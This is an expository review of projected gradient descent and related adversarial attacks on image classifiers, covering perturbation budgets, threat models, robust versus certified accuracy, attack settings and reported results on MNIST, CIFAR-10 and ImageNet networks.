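# Projected gradient descent attacks on image classifiers, and how adversarial training, Gaussian smoothing and network design compare as defences

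## Images, perturbation sizes and how accuracy under attack is measured

An image classifier takes the pixel values of a picture and returns one label from a fixed list, such as the digit in a scan or the animal in a photograph. Most modern classifiers are neural networks, and they make few mistakes on ordinary test pictures. But an attacker can take an image that the network labels correctly and change its pixels by amounts too small for a person to notice, so that the network gives it a different label. Researchers call the altered image an adversarial example.

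Projected gradient descent (PGD) is a standard way to make an adversarial image. It alters an image in small steps that raise the network's error, while keeping the total change within a fixed limit. Among the defences, adversarial training trains the network on such images, Gaussian smoothing takes a vote over the network's predictions on many noisy copies of the image, and some network designs limit how fast the output can change as the image changes. Any comparison of these defences depends on which images the test uses, how large a change it allows, what the attacker knows and how the tester counts failures.

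### The first adversarial examples

Two groups found the effect independently in 2013. Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017), in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, first presented in 2013, attacked a linear support vector machine trained to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. This type of classifier separates two classes with a flat boundary. Their algorithm changed an image of a 3 step by step in the direction that lowered the classifier's score for "3", and pulled it back whenever the changes, summed over the image, exceeded 5,000 grey levels. The classifier soon labelled the image a 7, although it looked only slightly like one. They did not claim that the change was invisible. Their main concern was malicious PDF files, where an attacker needed to add only 5 to 10 keywords to get past a linear classifier almost every time. Neural networks seemed harder to evade in the PDF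 test, but largely because their score was so flat in places that the search had no slope to follow.

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) introduced attacks that change an image invisibly, and coined the term "adversarial example". They looked for the smallest change, measured by Euclidean length, that would make a network return a chosen wrong label while keeping every pixel in its legal range. Finding the exact minimum is hard, so they approximated it with a general-purpose optimiser. They succeeded on every sample they tried, for every network they studied. One of these was AlexNet, then a leading network for photographs, which they caused to label assorted pictures "ostrich".

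Their experiments on digits also compared crafted changes with random noise. Against a small network with two hidden layers of 100 units, crafted changes averaging 0.062 per pixel (as a root mean square, on a scale where black and white lie 1 apart) produced an error rate of 100%. Gaussian noise of almost the same size, 0.06, produced an error rate of 2.2%, barely above the network's 2% on unaltered digits. Even with noise of size 1, which left the digits barely readable to a person, the network classified about half of them correctly. Changes that fool the network are therefore rare among all possible small changes, and accuracy under random noise is almost no guide to accuracy under attack.

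The same changes fooled other networks too, though much less often. A network of a different shape, trained on the same images, misclassified 26.2% of the examples that Szegedy and his co-authors had crafted against the first. A network trained on a separate half of the data misclassified 5.9%. When they enlarged the changes to 0.1 per pixel, these rates rose to 98% and 43%, while Gaussian noise of that size still caused error rates below 3%. They guessed that adversarial examples occupy pockets of very low probability that lie close to almost every image, but said they did not understand how often such pockets occur. Theoretical work on the question continues, for instance in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026).

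### Two datasets and a loss

Much of the evidence comes from two collections of small images. *THE MNIST DATABASE*, by LeCun, Cortes and Burges, describes and distributes MNIST, a set of 60,000 training and 10,000 test images of handwritten digits. Each image has 28 × 28 grey pixels, so it consists of 784 numbers, ranging from 0 for the background to 255 for full ink. The task is easy by modern standards. LeCun, Cortes and Burges list test error rates of 12% for a plain linear classifier, 0.95% for the early convolutional network LeNet-5, and 0.23% for a committee of 35 convolutional networks.

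CIFAR-10 is harder. It has 50,000 training and 10,000 test images in ten classes, six of animals and four of vehicles (Krizhevsky, *The CIFAR-10 dataset*). Each image is 32 × 32 pixels, with a red, green and blue value for each pixel, or 3,072 numbers in all. Krizhevsky's early convolutional network misclassified 11% to 18% of the test images, depending on whether he enlarged the training set with altered copies. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) now puts the best published clean accuracy of undefended classifiers, meaning the share of unperturbed test images they classify correctly, at 99.5%.

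Nearly all work on attacks divides the pixel values by 255, so that they run from 0 to 1. An image is then a point x with d coordinates, where d is 784 for MNIST and 3,072 for CIFAR-10. A classifier maps this point to ten scores z₁, …, z₁₀, one for each class, and its answer is the class with the highest score. To train it, one first turns the scores into probabilities,

p_c = exp(z_c) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(z₁₀)),

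and then computes the cross-entropy loss, L = −log p_y, where y is the correct class. If the network gives the correct class a probability of 0.99, the loss is about 0.01. At a probability of 0.5 it is 0.69, and at 0.01 it is 4.6.

Training adjusts a network's weights to lower the average loss. The direction of each adjustment comes from the gradient, the list of slopes of the loss with respect to each weight. An attacker can instead keep the weights fixed, compute the slope of the loss with respect to each pixel value, and change the image to raise the loss. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) define the attacker's problem as finding, for an image x with label y, the change δ within a set of allowed changes that makes L(x + δ, y) as large as possible.

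*Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019) calls an attack untargeted if it aims for any wrong answer and targeted if it aims for a particular one. The accuracy figures that follow count any wrong answer as a success for the attacker.

### How large a change

Szegedy and his co-authors asked for the smallest change that works. Most later work fixes a limit in advance and asks whether any change within it works, which gives a percentage that one can compare across networks. The limit is the perturbation budget, written ε, and it means nothing until one states the norm, that is, the rule for measuring the size of the change δ = (δ₁, …, δ_d). Two norms dominate:

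- The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel value: ‖δ‖∞ = max |δᵢ|. Under an ℓ∞ budget the attacker may alter every value in the image, each by at most ε.
- The ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length of the whole change: ‖δ‖₂ = √(δ₁² + … + δ_d²). Under an ℓ2 budget he may concentrate the change on a few pixels or spread it thinly over all of them.

On MNIST the usual ℓ∞ budget is 0.3, the value that Mądry and his co-authors used. For CIFAR-10, *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public benchmark that ranks defended networks, set the budgets at 8/255 in the ℓ∞ norm and 0.5 in the ℓ2 norm. Both are still in use, and Bunzel counts 98 CIFAR-10 models on the benchmark under the first budget and 20 under the second.

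Mądry and his co-authors write ε = 8 for CIFAR-10 because they use the original pixel scale of 0 to 255, and some captions in Bunzel's paper also write ε = 8. On a scale from 0 to 1, this budget is 8/255, or about 0.031. A reader who mistakes it for 8 on that scale would conclude that the attacker could replace the picture with any other.

The principle behind these numbers, according to Croce and his co-authors, is that a budget should be small enough to leave the picture's true label unchanged. Mądry and colleagues point out that an attacker who may change every pixel by more than 0.5 can turn any image into the same uniform grey, so no classifier can do better than guessing. They raise this against an earlier paper that reported 70% accuracy at ε = 0.7, which is possible only if that paper's attack was weak. The MNIST budget of 0.3 is visible as a grey haze, but it leaves a dark stroke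 darker than its background. The CIFAR-10 budget is about a tenth as large because natural photographs carry much of their information in small differences of shade.

A limit on the ℓ∞ norm also limits the ℓ2 norm. If no pixel value changes by more than ε, each of the d squared changes is at most ε², so the ℓ2 length of the whole change is at most √(dε²) = ε√d. For CIFAR-10, d is 3,072 and √d is about 55.4, so an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 allows an ℓ2 length of up to 1.74. An attack reaches that maximum when it changes every value by the full 8/255, up or down.

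| Dataset and budget | Values per image | Largest change to one value | Largest ℓ2 length |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ℓ∞ 0.3 | 784 | 0.3 | 8.4 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 3,072 | 0.031 | 1.74 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 3,072 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Each CIFAR-10 budget allows changes that the other forbids. Changing every value by 8/255 gives an ℓ2 length more than three times the ℓ2 budget, while changing a single value by 0.5 stays within the ℓ2 budget but is about sixteen times the ℓ∞ budget. Bunzel treats ℓ2 0.5 as the weaker threat, and defending against it does reduce accuracy less, but a network that withstands changes within one budget may not withstand those within the other.

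A guarantee does carry over at a suitably reduced size. *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers* (2019) states that a network that withstands every change of ℓ2 length r also withstands every change of ℓ∞ size r/√d, where d is the input dimension. The reduction is large when d is high. On CIFAR-10, a proof for ℓ2 0.5 covers ℓ∞ changes of only about 2.3/255. Covering the standard 8/255 this way requires a proof at ℓ2 1.739, according to *Boosting the Certified Robustness of L-infinity Distance Nets* (2021). Such a proof must also rule out many changes that the ℓ∞ attacker could never make, so failure at ℓ2 1.739 does not imply failure at ℓ∞ 8/255.

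### What the attacker knows

A budget limits what the attacker may do to the image. A full threat model, as *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) uses the term, also specifies the attacker's goals and knowledge. The paper argues that without a stated threat model, a claim that a defence works is either impossible or trivially easy to refute.

Evaluations usually assume the worst case for the defender, a white-box attacker who knows the network's design, its weights and the details of any defence, and can compute gradients through all of it. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025), which reviews this literature for lessons about language models, gives two reasons for this convention. Full access permits the strongest attacks and so the most accurate measurement, and a defence that relies on secrecy fails once attackers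 learn how it works.

Early experiments suggest that keeping a classifier secret gives little protection. Biggio and colleagues repeated their PDF attack without access to the classifier. They trained a substitute on 100 files, using labels obtained from the target, and attacked the substitute. The resulting files evaded the target only slightly less often than those from the original attack. Szegedy and colleagues found that adversarial examples transfer between networks, which also helps an attacker without the weights. However, the transfer rates were much lower at the smallest distortions, so such an attacker may have to make a larger change.

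### Clean, robust and certified accuracy

The ideal measure is true robustness, the share of images that a network f classifies correctly and would still classify correctly after any change within the budget ε. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) defines this as the probability, for a randomly drawn image X with label Y, that f(X) = Y and f gives the same answer at every point within ε of X. At ε = 0 this is clean accuracy, and it cannot rise as ε grows.

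Nobody can exactly compute worst-case accuracy under attack for a network of useful size. There are far too many allowed changes to try one by one, and Croce and his colleagues note that the problem is NP-hard even for networks with a single layer, so no known method solves it efficiently in general. Researchers instead look for upper and lower bounds.

Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a network still classifies correctly under a stated attack and budget. One successful change proves that an image is vulnerable, but a failed search doesn't prove that it is safe, because a better search might have succeeded. Robust accuracy is therefore an upper bound on true robustness, and a weak attack inflates it. Croce and colleagues list step size and number of steps among the settings that can make a network look more robust than it is, so they evaluate every entry with AutoAttack, a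 fixed set of four attacks.

Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and for which a proof rules out any change of answer within the perturbation budget. It is a lower bound on the network's true accuracy under attack, because an image without a proof may still be safe. Suppose a network classifies 9,000 of 10,000 test images correctly, an attack breaks 4,000 of these, and proofs cover 3,000. The true accuracy under attack then lies between 30% and 50%, because the 2,000 images that survived the attack but have no proof may or may not be safe.

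The size of that gap varies greatly between defences. Brau and colleagues stress that robustness and provable robustness are separate properties. A network may be very hard to fool even when there is no way to prove it, while a linear classifier has an exact formula for its safe distance, which may be tiny. They add that a certificate shows that an answer is stable, not that it is correct, which is why certified accuracy counts only images that the network also labels correctly. Croce and colleagues find that lower bounds are often far too pessimistic, especially for networks not trained with certification in mind, and their benchmark reports only upper bounds.

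Certified accuracy therefore cannot be ranked directly against accuracy under attack. If one network has a certified accuracy of 50% and another has a robust accuracy of 60% under attack at the same budget, the first is robust on at least 50% of the images and the second on at most 60%, so either may be the more robust.

All of these measures share the limits of the norms they use. No reader would notice a handwritten digit shifted sideways by one pixel, but the shift changes values along the edge of the stroke from near 0 to near 1, far more than a budget of 0.3 allows. Small rotations and colour changes raise the same problem, as do natural corruptions, which RobustBench scores on a separate list by average accuracy, with no attacker involved. Croce and his co-authors therefore regard robustness to small norm-bounded changes as necessary for a robust classifier but not sufficient.

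## How projected gradient descent builds a perturbation

PGD raises the loss L(x + δ, y) as far as it can within the budget, while keeping every pixel value of x + δ between 0 and 1. No formula gives the best δ for a deep network, so PGD builds its perturbation from a series of gradients. Each gradient g = (g₁, …, g_d) contains the slopes of the loss with respect to all d pixel values, and computing it takes only one forward pass and one backward pass through the network.

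### A single step

Close to the image x, the loss behaves almost like a straight-line function of the change:

L(x + δ, y) ≈ L(x, y) + g₁δ₁ + … + g_dδ_d.

Under an ℓ∞ budget each δᵢ may take any value between −ε and ε, whatever the others do. The sum is therefore largest when every pixel value moves by the full ε, upwards where its slope is positive and downwards where it is negative:

δ = ε · sign(g).

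The loss then rises by about ε(|g₁| + … + |g_d|). *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) derived this attack and named it the fast gradient sign method (FGSM).

They also used the sum to argue that adversarial examples need no exotic explanation. In a linear model with d inputs and weights of average size m, the sign step shifts the score by εmd, which grows with the number of pixels even though no pixel changes by more than ε. With 784 pixels and an average weight size of 0.05, moving every value by 0.1 shifts the score by 3.9. Random noise shifts the score far less because its effects largely cancel. If each pixel value moves up or down by ε at random, the typical shift is ε√(g₁² + … + g_d²), which can be up to √d times smaller than the shift from the sign step. That factor is 28 on MNIST and about 55 on CIFAR-10, which helps to explain why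 the networks of Szegedy and his co-authors coped so well with Gaussian noise.

For a linear two-class model such as logistic regression, FGSM finds the worst change exactly. Goodfellow and colleagues trained one to tell 3s from 7s with an error rate of 1.6%, and the attack raised this to 99% at ε = 0.25. For deeper networks, FGSM relies on a linear approximation of the loss, but at the same ε, a maxout network, whose units are piecewise linear, still misclassified 89.4% of the altered MNIST digits. They took this as evidence that networks behave too much like linear models to resist such changes.

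An ℓ2 budget limits the combined size of the changes to all pixel values, so the attacker should change a value more where the slope is steeper. The sum g₁δ₁ + … + g_dδ_d equals ‖g‖₂‖δ‖₂ times the cosine of the angle between g and δ, so it is largest when they point in the same direction. The best step is therefore δ = εg/‖g‖₂, which raises the loss by about ε‖g‖₂.

Each norm has its own steepest step because each allows a differently shaped set of changes. The ℓ∞ set is a box, and the steepest step goes to a corner, while the ℓ2 set is a ball, and the steepest step follows the gradient to the surface. *Norm-Constrained Flows and Sign-Based Optimization* (2025) gives the general rule that the gain from the steepest step of length 1 equals the gradient's size in the "dual" norm. *The Geometry of Sign Gradient Descent* (2020) explains that if the budget instead limited the sum of the absolute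 changes, the steepest step would alter only the pixel value with the largest slope.

### From one step to many

The straight-line approximation gets worse as the image moves away from x because the slopes change size and some change sign, but FGSM computes them only once. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, therefore divided the move into small steps and recomputed the gradient before each one. Each step changed every pixel value by 1 on the scale of 0 to 255, and any value that had moved more than ε from the original was brought back to that limit. The number of steps was the smaller of ε + 4 and 1.25ε, so 10 steps for ε = 8, which was just enough to reach the edge of the budget while keeping the amount of computation manageable. They called this the basic iterative method.

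They compared the iterated attack with FGSM on 50,000 photographs from ImageNet, a collection with 1,000 classes, using an undefended Inception v3 network. FGSM roughly halved the network's accuracy at the smallest budget, ε = 2, but larger budgets lowered it little further until ε passed 32. By then the added pattern was beginning to destroy the picture itself. For budgets below 48, the iterated attack fooled the network more often than FGSM and made finer changes.

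Mądry and colleagues found that, on MNIST and CIFAR-10, the directions of such perturbations aligned less with the gradient at the original image as the budget grew, and some pointed against it. Near the image, FGSM sometimes raised the loss faster, but in the CIFAR-10 examples they plotted, the iterated attack always reached a higher loss by the edge of the budget. A linear approximation of the loss therefore works well for small perturbations but misses some of the increase in loss that larger ones can cause.

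Their version of the iterated attack starts at a random point within the budget, and "PGD" refers to this version in most later work. The attack is called "descent" even though it increases the loss, because raising the loss is the same as lowering its negative.

### The algorithm in both norms

The attacker chooses a budget ε, a step size α and a number of steps k. After the random start, the attack repeats the other four operations k times.

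| Operation | ℓ∞ budget | ℓ2 budget |
|---|---|---|
| Random start | Draw each δᵢ evenly from −ε to ε | Draw a random direction and a length up to ε |
| Gradient | Compute g at the current image x + δ | Compute g at the current image x + δ |
| Step | Add α · sign(g) to δ | Add α · g/‖g‖₂ to δ |
| Projection | Clip each δᵢ to the range −ε to ε | If ‖δ‖₂ exceeds ε, multiply δ by ε/‖δ‖₂ |
| Valid pixels | Clip each value of x + δ to 0 to 1 | Clip each value of x + δ to 0 to 1 |

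Projection replaces a perturbation that has left the allowed set with the nearest one inside it. It clips each coordinate separately if the set is a box (an ℓ∞ budget) and shrinks the whole perturbation towards the centre if the set is a ball (an ℓ2 budget). The attack then clips the image to the valid pixel range. This never enlarges the perturbation, because the original image already has valid pixel values, so the result stays within the budget. The two steps together give the nearest allowed image under an ℓ∞ budget, while under an ℓ2 budget the result is always allowed but may not be quite the nearest.

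*Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020) defines projected gradient descent more generally, with a step proportional to the gradient itself. Such steps can be tiny when the network is confident. If the correct class has a probability of 0.9999, the slope of the cross-entropy loss with respect to that class's score is 0.0001 in size, 5,000 times smaller than at a probability of 0.5. Taking the gradient's sign or dividing the gradient by its length keeps the step the same size however flat the loss is, unless the gradient is exactly zero. Mądry and colleagues say they use the sign because it makes the step size easier to choose.

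Haldar and Song (2023), in *On Neural Network Approximation of Ideal Adversarial Attack*, describe PGD as a stepwise version of a continuous climb, in which a point follows the gradient uphill inside an ℓ∞ box. Once a pixel value reaches its limit, it stays there while the others keep changing, so the point slides along the faces of the box. FGSM is the extreme case, where a single step from the original image uses the entire budget.

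### A worked example

In a small example, an image has three pixels and a classifier chooses between two classes. The margin is the predicted class's score minus the other class's score, and it is a linear function of the pixels with weights (2, −1.5, 1). The classifier labels this image correctly with a margin of 0.10. The loss rises as the margin falls, so the attacker should lower the first and third pixels and raise the second. For simplicity, the attack starts at the original image, and no pixel is near 0 or 1.

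With an ℓ∞ budget of 0.03 and steps of 0.01, each step moves all three pixels by 0.01 and lowers the margin by 0.01 × (2 + 1.5 + 1) = 0.045. With an ℓ2 budget of 0.05 and steps of 0.02, each step lowers the margin by 0.02 × √(2² + 1.5² + 1²), or about 0.054.

| Step | ℓ∞: change to each pixel | Margin | ℓ2: length of the change | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.100 | 0 | 0.100 |
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.055 | 0.02 | 0.046 |
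| 2 | 0.02 | 0.010 | 0.04 | −0.008 |
| 3 | 0.03 | −0.035 | 0.06, scaled back to 0.05 | −0.035 |
| 4 | 0.04, clipped to 0.03 | −0.035 | 0.07, scaled back to 0.05 | −0.035 |

The ℓ∞ attack changes the predicted class at the third step, when the margin falls to 0.10 − 0.135 = −0.035, and projection undoes the fourth step. The ℓ2 attack changes it at the second step, and projection scales back the third. Both attacks end with a margin near −0.035, which is a coincidence of the chosen budgets.

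In the end, the ℓ∞ attack changes the pixels by (−0.03, 0.03, −0.03), and the ℓ2 attack changes them in proportion to the weights, by about (−0.037, 0.028, −0.019). The ℓ∞ perturbation has a Euclidean length of 0.052, slightly over the ℓ2 budget, and the ℓ2 perturbation changes one pixel by more than the ℓ∞ budget allows.

Because this score is linear, the gradient always points the same way, and a single FGSM step of 0.03 would have reached the same corner. The smallest ℓ∞ budget that works here is 0.10/4.5, or about 0.022. In a deep network the gradient's direction can change after every step, so neither the single step nor the division is exact.

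### Step size, steps, restarts and targets

An attack that takes k steps of size α can move each pixel value by at most kα. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017) therefore sets the step size to at least ε/k, so that an attack starting at the original image can reach the edge of the budget. After a random start, a pixel value may have to move from one edge to the other, a distance of 2ε. On MNIST, Mądry and colleagues took 40 steps of 0.01 against a budget of 0.3, and on CIFAR-10 their strongest test took 20 steps of 2/255 against a budget of 8/255. The MNIST attack can move a pixel value by 0.4 in total, which is enough to get from the original image to the edge but not from one edge to the other.

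Smaller steps follow the loss more closely, but each one changes the image less. According to *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, the number of steps an attack needs generally grows with the perturbation budget and shrinks as the step size grows. For an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 and a step size of 1/255, attacks should converge within 100 or 1,000 steps, according to the paper. It recommends doubling the number of steps to check whether the attack succeeds on more images.

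Poor attack settings can hide most of a network's weakness. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) re-examines a defence made of several small CIFAR-10 networks, with a reported accuracy of 48.4% at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.01. Tripling the step size alone cut this to 26%. Accuracy fell to 20% with 50 steps and 10% with 250, after which more steps made no difference. Running the attack three times on each image lowered it to 7%. Auto-PGD, a later variant, starts with a step size of 2ε and automatically halves it when progress stalls. *Diversified Adversarial Attacks based on Conjugate Gradient Method* (2022) adopts the same rule.

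A restart repeats the whole attack from a new random point, and the image counts as broken if any run succeeds. Without the random start, every run would be identical. On an MNIST network that they had trained to resist PGD, Mądry and colleagues measured 93.2% robust accuracy after one run of 40 steps and 91.8% after one run of 100. Twenty runs of 40 steps gave 90.4%, and twenty of 100 gave 89.3%. Restarts therefore found failures that a longer single run missed, although twenty runs of 40 steps required eight times as many gradient computations as one run of 100.

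*Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty* (2019) reports a similar pattern for a robustly trained CIFAR-10 network. An attack with 100 steps and no restarts lowered its accuracy only from 57.4% to 57.2%. Marius Mosbach, an outside evaluator, then ran 100 steps with 1,000 restarts and measured 52.9%. He used only 1,000 test images, so chance could explain a point or two of the difference, but probably not all of it.

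A targeted attack aims for a chosen wrong label t by lowering L(x + δ, t), so the ℓ∞ step subtracts α · sign(g) rather than adding it. Kurakin and colleagues introduced an iterated version that targets the class to which the network assigns the lowest probability. Untargeted attacks on ImageNet often just confuse similar classes, such as two breeds of sled dog, and they wanted more revealing mistakes.

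Aiming for a specific wrong class can make the attack stronger, even when any wrong answer counts. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, attacked an undefended Inception v3 at a budget of 16/255. The network classified 25.9% of the images correctly under the untargeted iterated attack, but only 0.7% under the iterated attack aimed at the least likely class. The difference was slight on the robustly trained MNIST network of Mądry and his co-authors, where accuracy after 40 steps was 93.2% under the untargeted attack and 92.7% under the targeted one. With ten classes, an attacker can try all nine wrong labels in turn.

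### Cycles and early stopping

A test with 1,000 steps per image takes a lot of compute, most of it used on images that the attack never breaks. Doldo, Everett and colleagues (2025) found in *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* that much of this work is repeated, because PGD with a fixed step size and an ℓ∞ budget often returns to a perturbation it has already tried.

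The three-pixel example ended in the simplest such cycle, as the fourth ℓ∞ step led back to the same perturbation as the third. If the margin had started at 0.20, the attack would have reached the same corner with a margin of 0.065 left, and another 996 steps would have changed nothing. Longer cycles occur in real networks. A step may carry the perturbation past a peak of the loss along one edge of the box, where the slope reverses, so the next step carries it back. Because every step has the same length, the attack can alternate between the same two points indefinitely. Doldo and his co-authors also saw cycles of four or more points, mostly on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which is like CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes.

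Plain PGD can stop the first time a perturbation repeats without missing a successful one. Each step depends only on the current perturbation, so after a repeat the attack would go through the same sequence again, and nothing in that sequence fooled the network the first time. This holds only if the network always returns the same gradient for the same image and the step size stays fixed. It doesn't hold with momentum, which carries part of the previous step into the next. To detect repeats without storing every perturbation, the program stores a short hash of each and looks for a match.

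Doldo and colleagues tested the method on 12 defended networks from RobustBench, with steps of ε/4 and a limit of 1,000 steps per image. Early stopping left robust accuracy unchanged on all 12. It cut the number of gradient computations by 42% to 92% on five ImageNet networks and by 46% to 96% on three CIFAR-10 networks. On CIFAR-100, the number fell by about 96% on two networks but by less than 2% on two others, which took slightly longer to run because of the bookkeeping.

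These savings come from cycle detection alone, because the ordinary PGD in the comparison already stopped once it had fooled the network. Stopping at that point also saves steps, since the median number needed for images that the attack broke was three for eleven of the networks and two for the twelfth. Doldo and colleagues report that three widely used software libraries nevertheless ran every image to the full limit.

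### The loss surface and the first-order conjecture

PGD raises the loss step by step, so it can end at a local maximum, where the loss is higher than at any nearby point but may be much lower than elsewhere in the budget. A deep network's loss has many local maxima, so one would expect this to happen often. To investigate, Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from many random starting points within the ℓ∞ budget, on both undefended networks and networks trained to resist the attack.

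In sets of 20 runs on the same image, the loss rose in much the same way each time and soon levelled off. PGD was then run from 100,000 random starts for five images from each dataset, with each run continuing until the loss stopped rising. The final losses for a given image fell within a narrow range, with no extreme outliers.

The runs ended at different points, about as far apart as random points in the box would be, and the angles between the perturbations were close to 90°. Along the straight line from one end point to another, the loss dipped in the middle but stayed well above its value at a random point. The box thus seems to contain very many separate maxima with nearly equal loss, so it matters little which one PGD reaches.

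From this they conjectured that first-order attacks, which rely only on gradients of the loss with respect to the image, will not find much higher maxima than PGD does. If the conjecture holds, a network that withstands PGD withstands all first-order attacks. That would cover most practical attacks, since nearly all large-scale optimisation in machine learning uses gradients. They compare the idea to modern cryptography, whose security guarantees cover only attackers with limited computing power. They concede that isolated, much higher maxima may exist where gradient methods rarely reach. Even 100,000 starts sample a box with 784 or 3,072 dimensions only sparsely.

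Runs that reach similar losses can still lead the network to different answers. If an image's maxima lie close to the point where the network changes its answer, a small difference in loss may make one run fail and the next succeed. This may be why Mosbach's 1,000 restarts still lowered accuracy by several points. A few restarts usually achieve less. Doldo and colleagues tried a version of PGD that jumps to a new random start whenever it detects a cycle, with a total of 500 steps per image. On seven CIFAR networks, it lowered accuracy by at most 0.34 percentage points compared with a single run.

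Their figures also show how much weaker plain PGD is than AutoAttack, the set of attacks that RobustBench uses. Robust accuracy under the two differed by no more than 1 percentage point for all but one of the ImageNet networks, 3 points for CIFAR-10 and 7 for CIFAR-100. The comparison is only a loose test of the conjecture, because AutoAttack also maximises a different loss function and includes an attack that uses no gradients. But a gap of several points could change which of two defences ranks higher.

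## What the attack does to undefended MNIST and CIFAR-10 classifiers

At the usual budgets, an undefended classifier loses nearly all of its accuracy. Mądry and colleagues trained a small convolutional network that classified 99.2% of the MNIST test digits correctly. FGSM, which takes a single gradient step, cut this to 6.4% at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3. PGD lowers accuracy further. In *Probabilistically Robust Learning* (2022), it cuts an undefended MNIST network's accuracy from 99.37% to 0.01% at the same budget.

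CIFAR-10 networks withstand a one-step attack better than MNIST networks do, but not an attack of several steps. Mądry and his co-authors attacked two undefended ResNets, the second with layers ten times as wide as the first's. ResNets are convolutional networks in which each block of layers adds a correction to its input. The budget was 8/255 and the PGD steps were 2/255.

| Attack | Accuracy, ordinary ResNet | Accuracy, wide ResNet |
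|---|---|---|
| None | 92.7% | 95.2% |
| FGSM | 27.5% | 32.7% |
| FGSM after a small random step | 19.6% | 25.1% |
| PGD, 7 steps | 1.2% | 4.1% |
| PGD, 20 steps | 0.8% | 3.5% |

The wide network did slightly better under every attack, but FGSM alone would have put its robust accuracy almost 30 points too high.

The true figure is probably even lower than 3.5%. Mądry and his co-authors also ran seven-step PGD on one wide undefended network and gave the resulting images to another, trained from different random starting weights. The second network classified 0.0% of them correctly. The wide network classified 10.9% of images made on the ordinary ResNet correctly. An attacker who can train a similar network therefore hardly needs the target's weights. Szegedy and his co-authors had seen much weaker transfer between networks, but they used the smallest changes that would work, whereas 8/255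 is far more than most images require.

### Smaller budgets and newer networks

*SIFT-Graph* (He, Liang and colleagues, 2025) measured how accuracy falls as the attack's budget grows. Its undefended baselines were a ResNet-50 and a ViT-B/16, a vision transformer that cuts the image into square patches and compares them with one another. The PGD attacks had full access to the weights and used the same settings throughout.

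| ℓ∞ budget | In units of 1/255 | Accuracy, ResNet-50 | Accuracy, ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 94.65% | 97.88% |
| 0.0010 | 0.26 | 17.06% | 48.40% |
| 0.0018 | 0.46 | 10.56% | 33.60% |
| 0.0032 | 0.82 | 6.55% | 15.60% |
| 0.0056 | 1.4 | 1.25% | 4.10% |
| 0.0100 | 2.6 | 0.70% | 0.80% |
| 0.0178 | 4.5 | 0.47% | 0.00% |
| 0.0316 | 8.1 | 0.23% | 0.00% |

One grey level, or 1/255, is the smallest change that an ordinary image file can record. At that budget, the table implies an accuracy between 1% and 7% for the ResNet and between 4% and 16% for the transformer. Both fall below about 4% at 2/255 and below 1% at 4/255. The transformer is more accurate under the smallest changes, but this advantage disappears well before 8/255. Better attack settings could only lower these figures, so the low accuracy does not depend on a particular step size or number of steps.

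The comparison with older networks needs caution because ViT-B/16 models normally enlarge a CIFAR-10 picture to 224 × 224 pixels before classifying it. An attack on the enlarged picture can alter 150,528 values rather than 3,072, so the same ℓ∞ budget gives the attacker more freedom.

Yagoda, Abu-Hussein and Giryes (2025), in *Diffusion Models are Robust Pretrainers*, also attacked a ViT-B/16 fine-tuned on CIFAR-10. It kept 44.01% accuracy under FGSM, 0.27% under 20-step PGD and 0.00% under AutoAttack. Its clean accuracy, 97.88%, is the same as the transformer's in the table, so both groups may have tested the same public model, and their results may not be independent. The paper also reports 52.04% accuracy under ten-step PGD, which is higher than under FGSM's single step. Ten extra steps alone are unlikely to explain the drop from 52.04% to 0.27%, so the two PGD runs probably differed in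 other settings too.

An undefended network is no safer under an ℓ2 budget of 0.5. In *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026) attacked a normally trained wide ResNet with a version of Auto-PGD, limiting the sum of all absolute changes (the ℓ1 norm) to 4. The attack broke 96.9% of the CIFAR-10 images that the network had classified correctly, and still broke 93.0% when they also capped the change to any single value at 8/255.

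Those capped perturbations fit within both standard CIFAR-10 budgets, 8/255 in ℓ∞ and 0.5 in ℓ2. Each squared change is at most 8/255 times its absolute size, and the absolute sizes add up to at most 4, so the squares add up to at most 4 × 8/255, or about 0.125. This limits the ℓ2 length to about 0.35. At an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, the network can therefore keep no more than 7% of its correct answers. The experiment also shows that the attack doesn't depend much on large changes to a few pixels. An ℓ1 budget of 4 spread evenly over all 3,072 values changes each by about a third of a grey level.

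### Random noise of the same size

Random changes within the same limits lower accuracy very little. For each test image, *Probabilistically Robust Learning* draws 100 perturbations uniformly at random from the ℓ∞ box and averages the accuracy over them.

| Dataset and budget | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under random noise | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | 99.37% | 98.82% | 0.01% |
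| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 94.38% | 91.31% | 1.25% |

Some CIFAR-10 images were more sensitive to noise than the average suggests. Only 79.17% of the images kept the correct label in at least 99% of the draws. So the network classified at least 15% of the images correctly without noise but got them wrong in more than 1% of the noisy draws.

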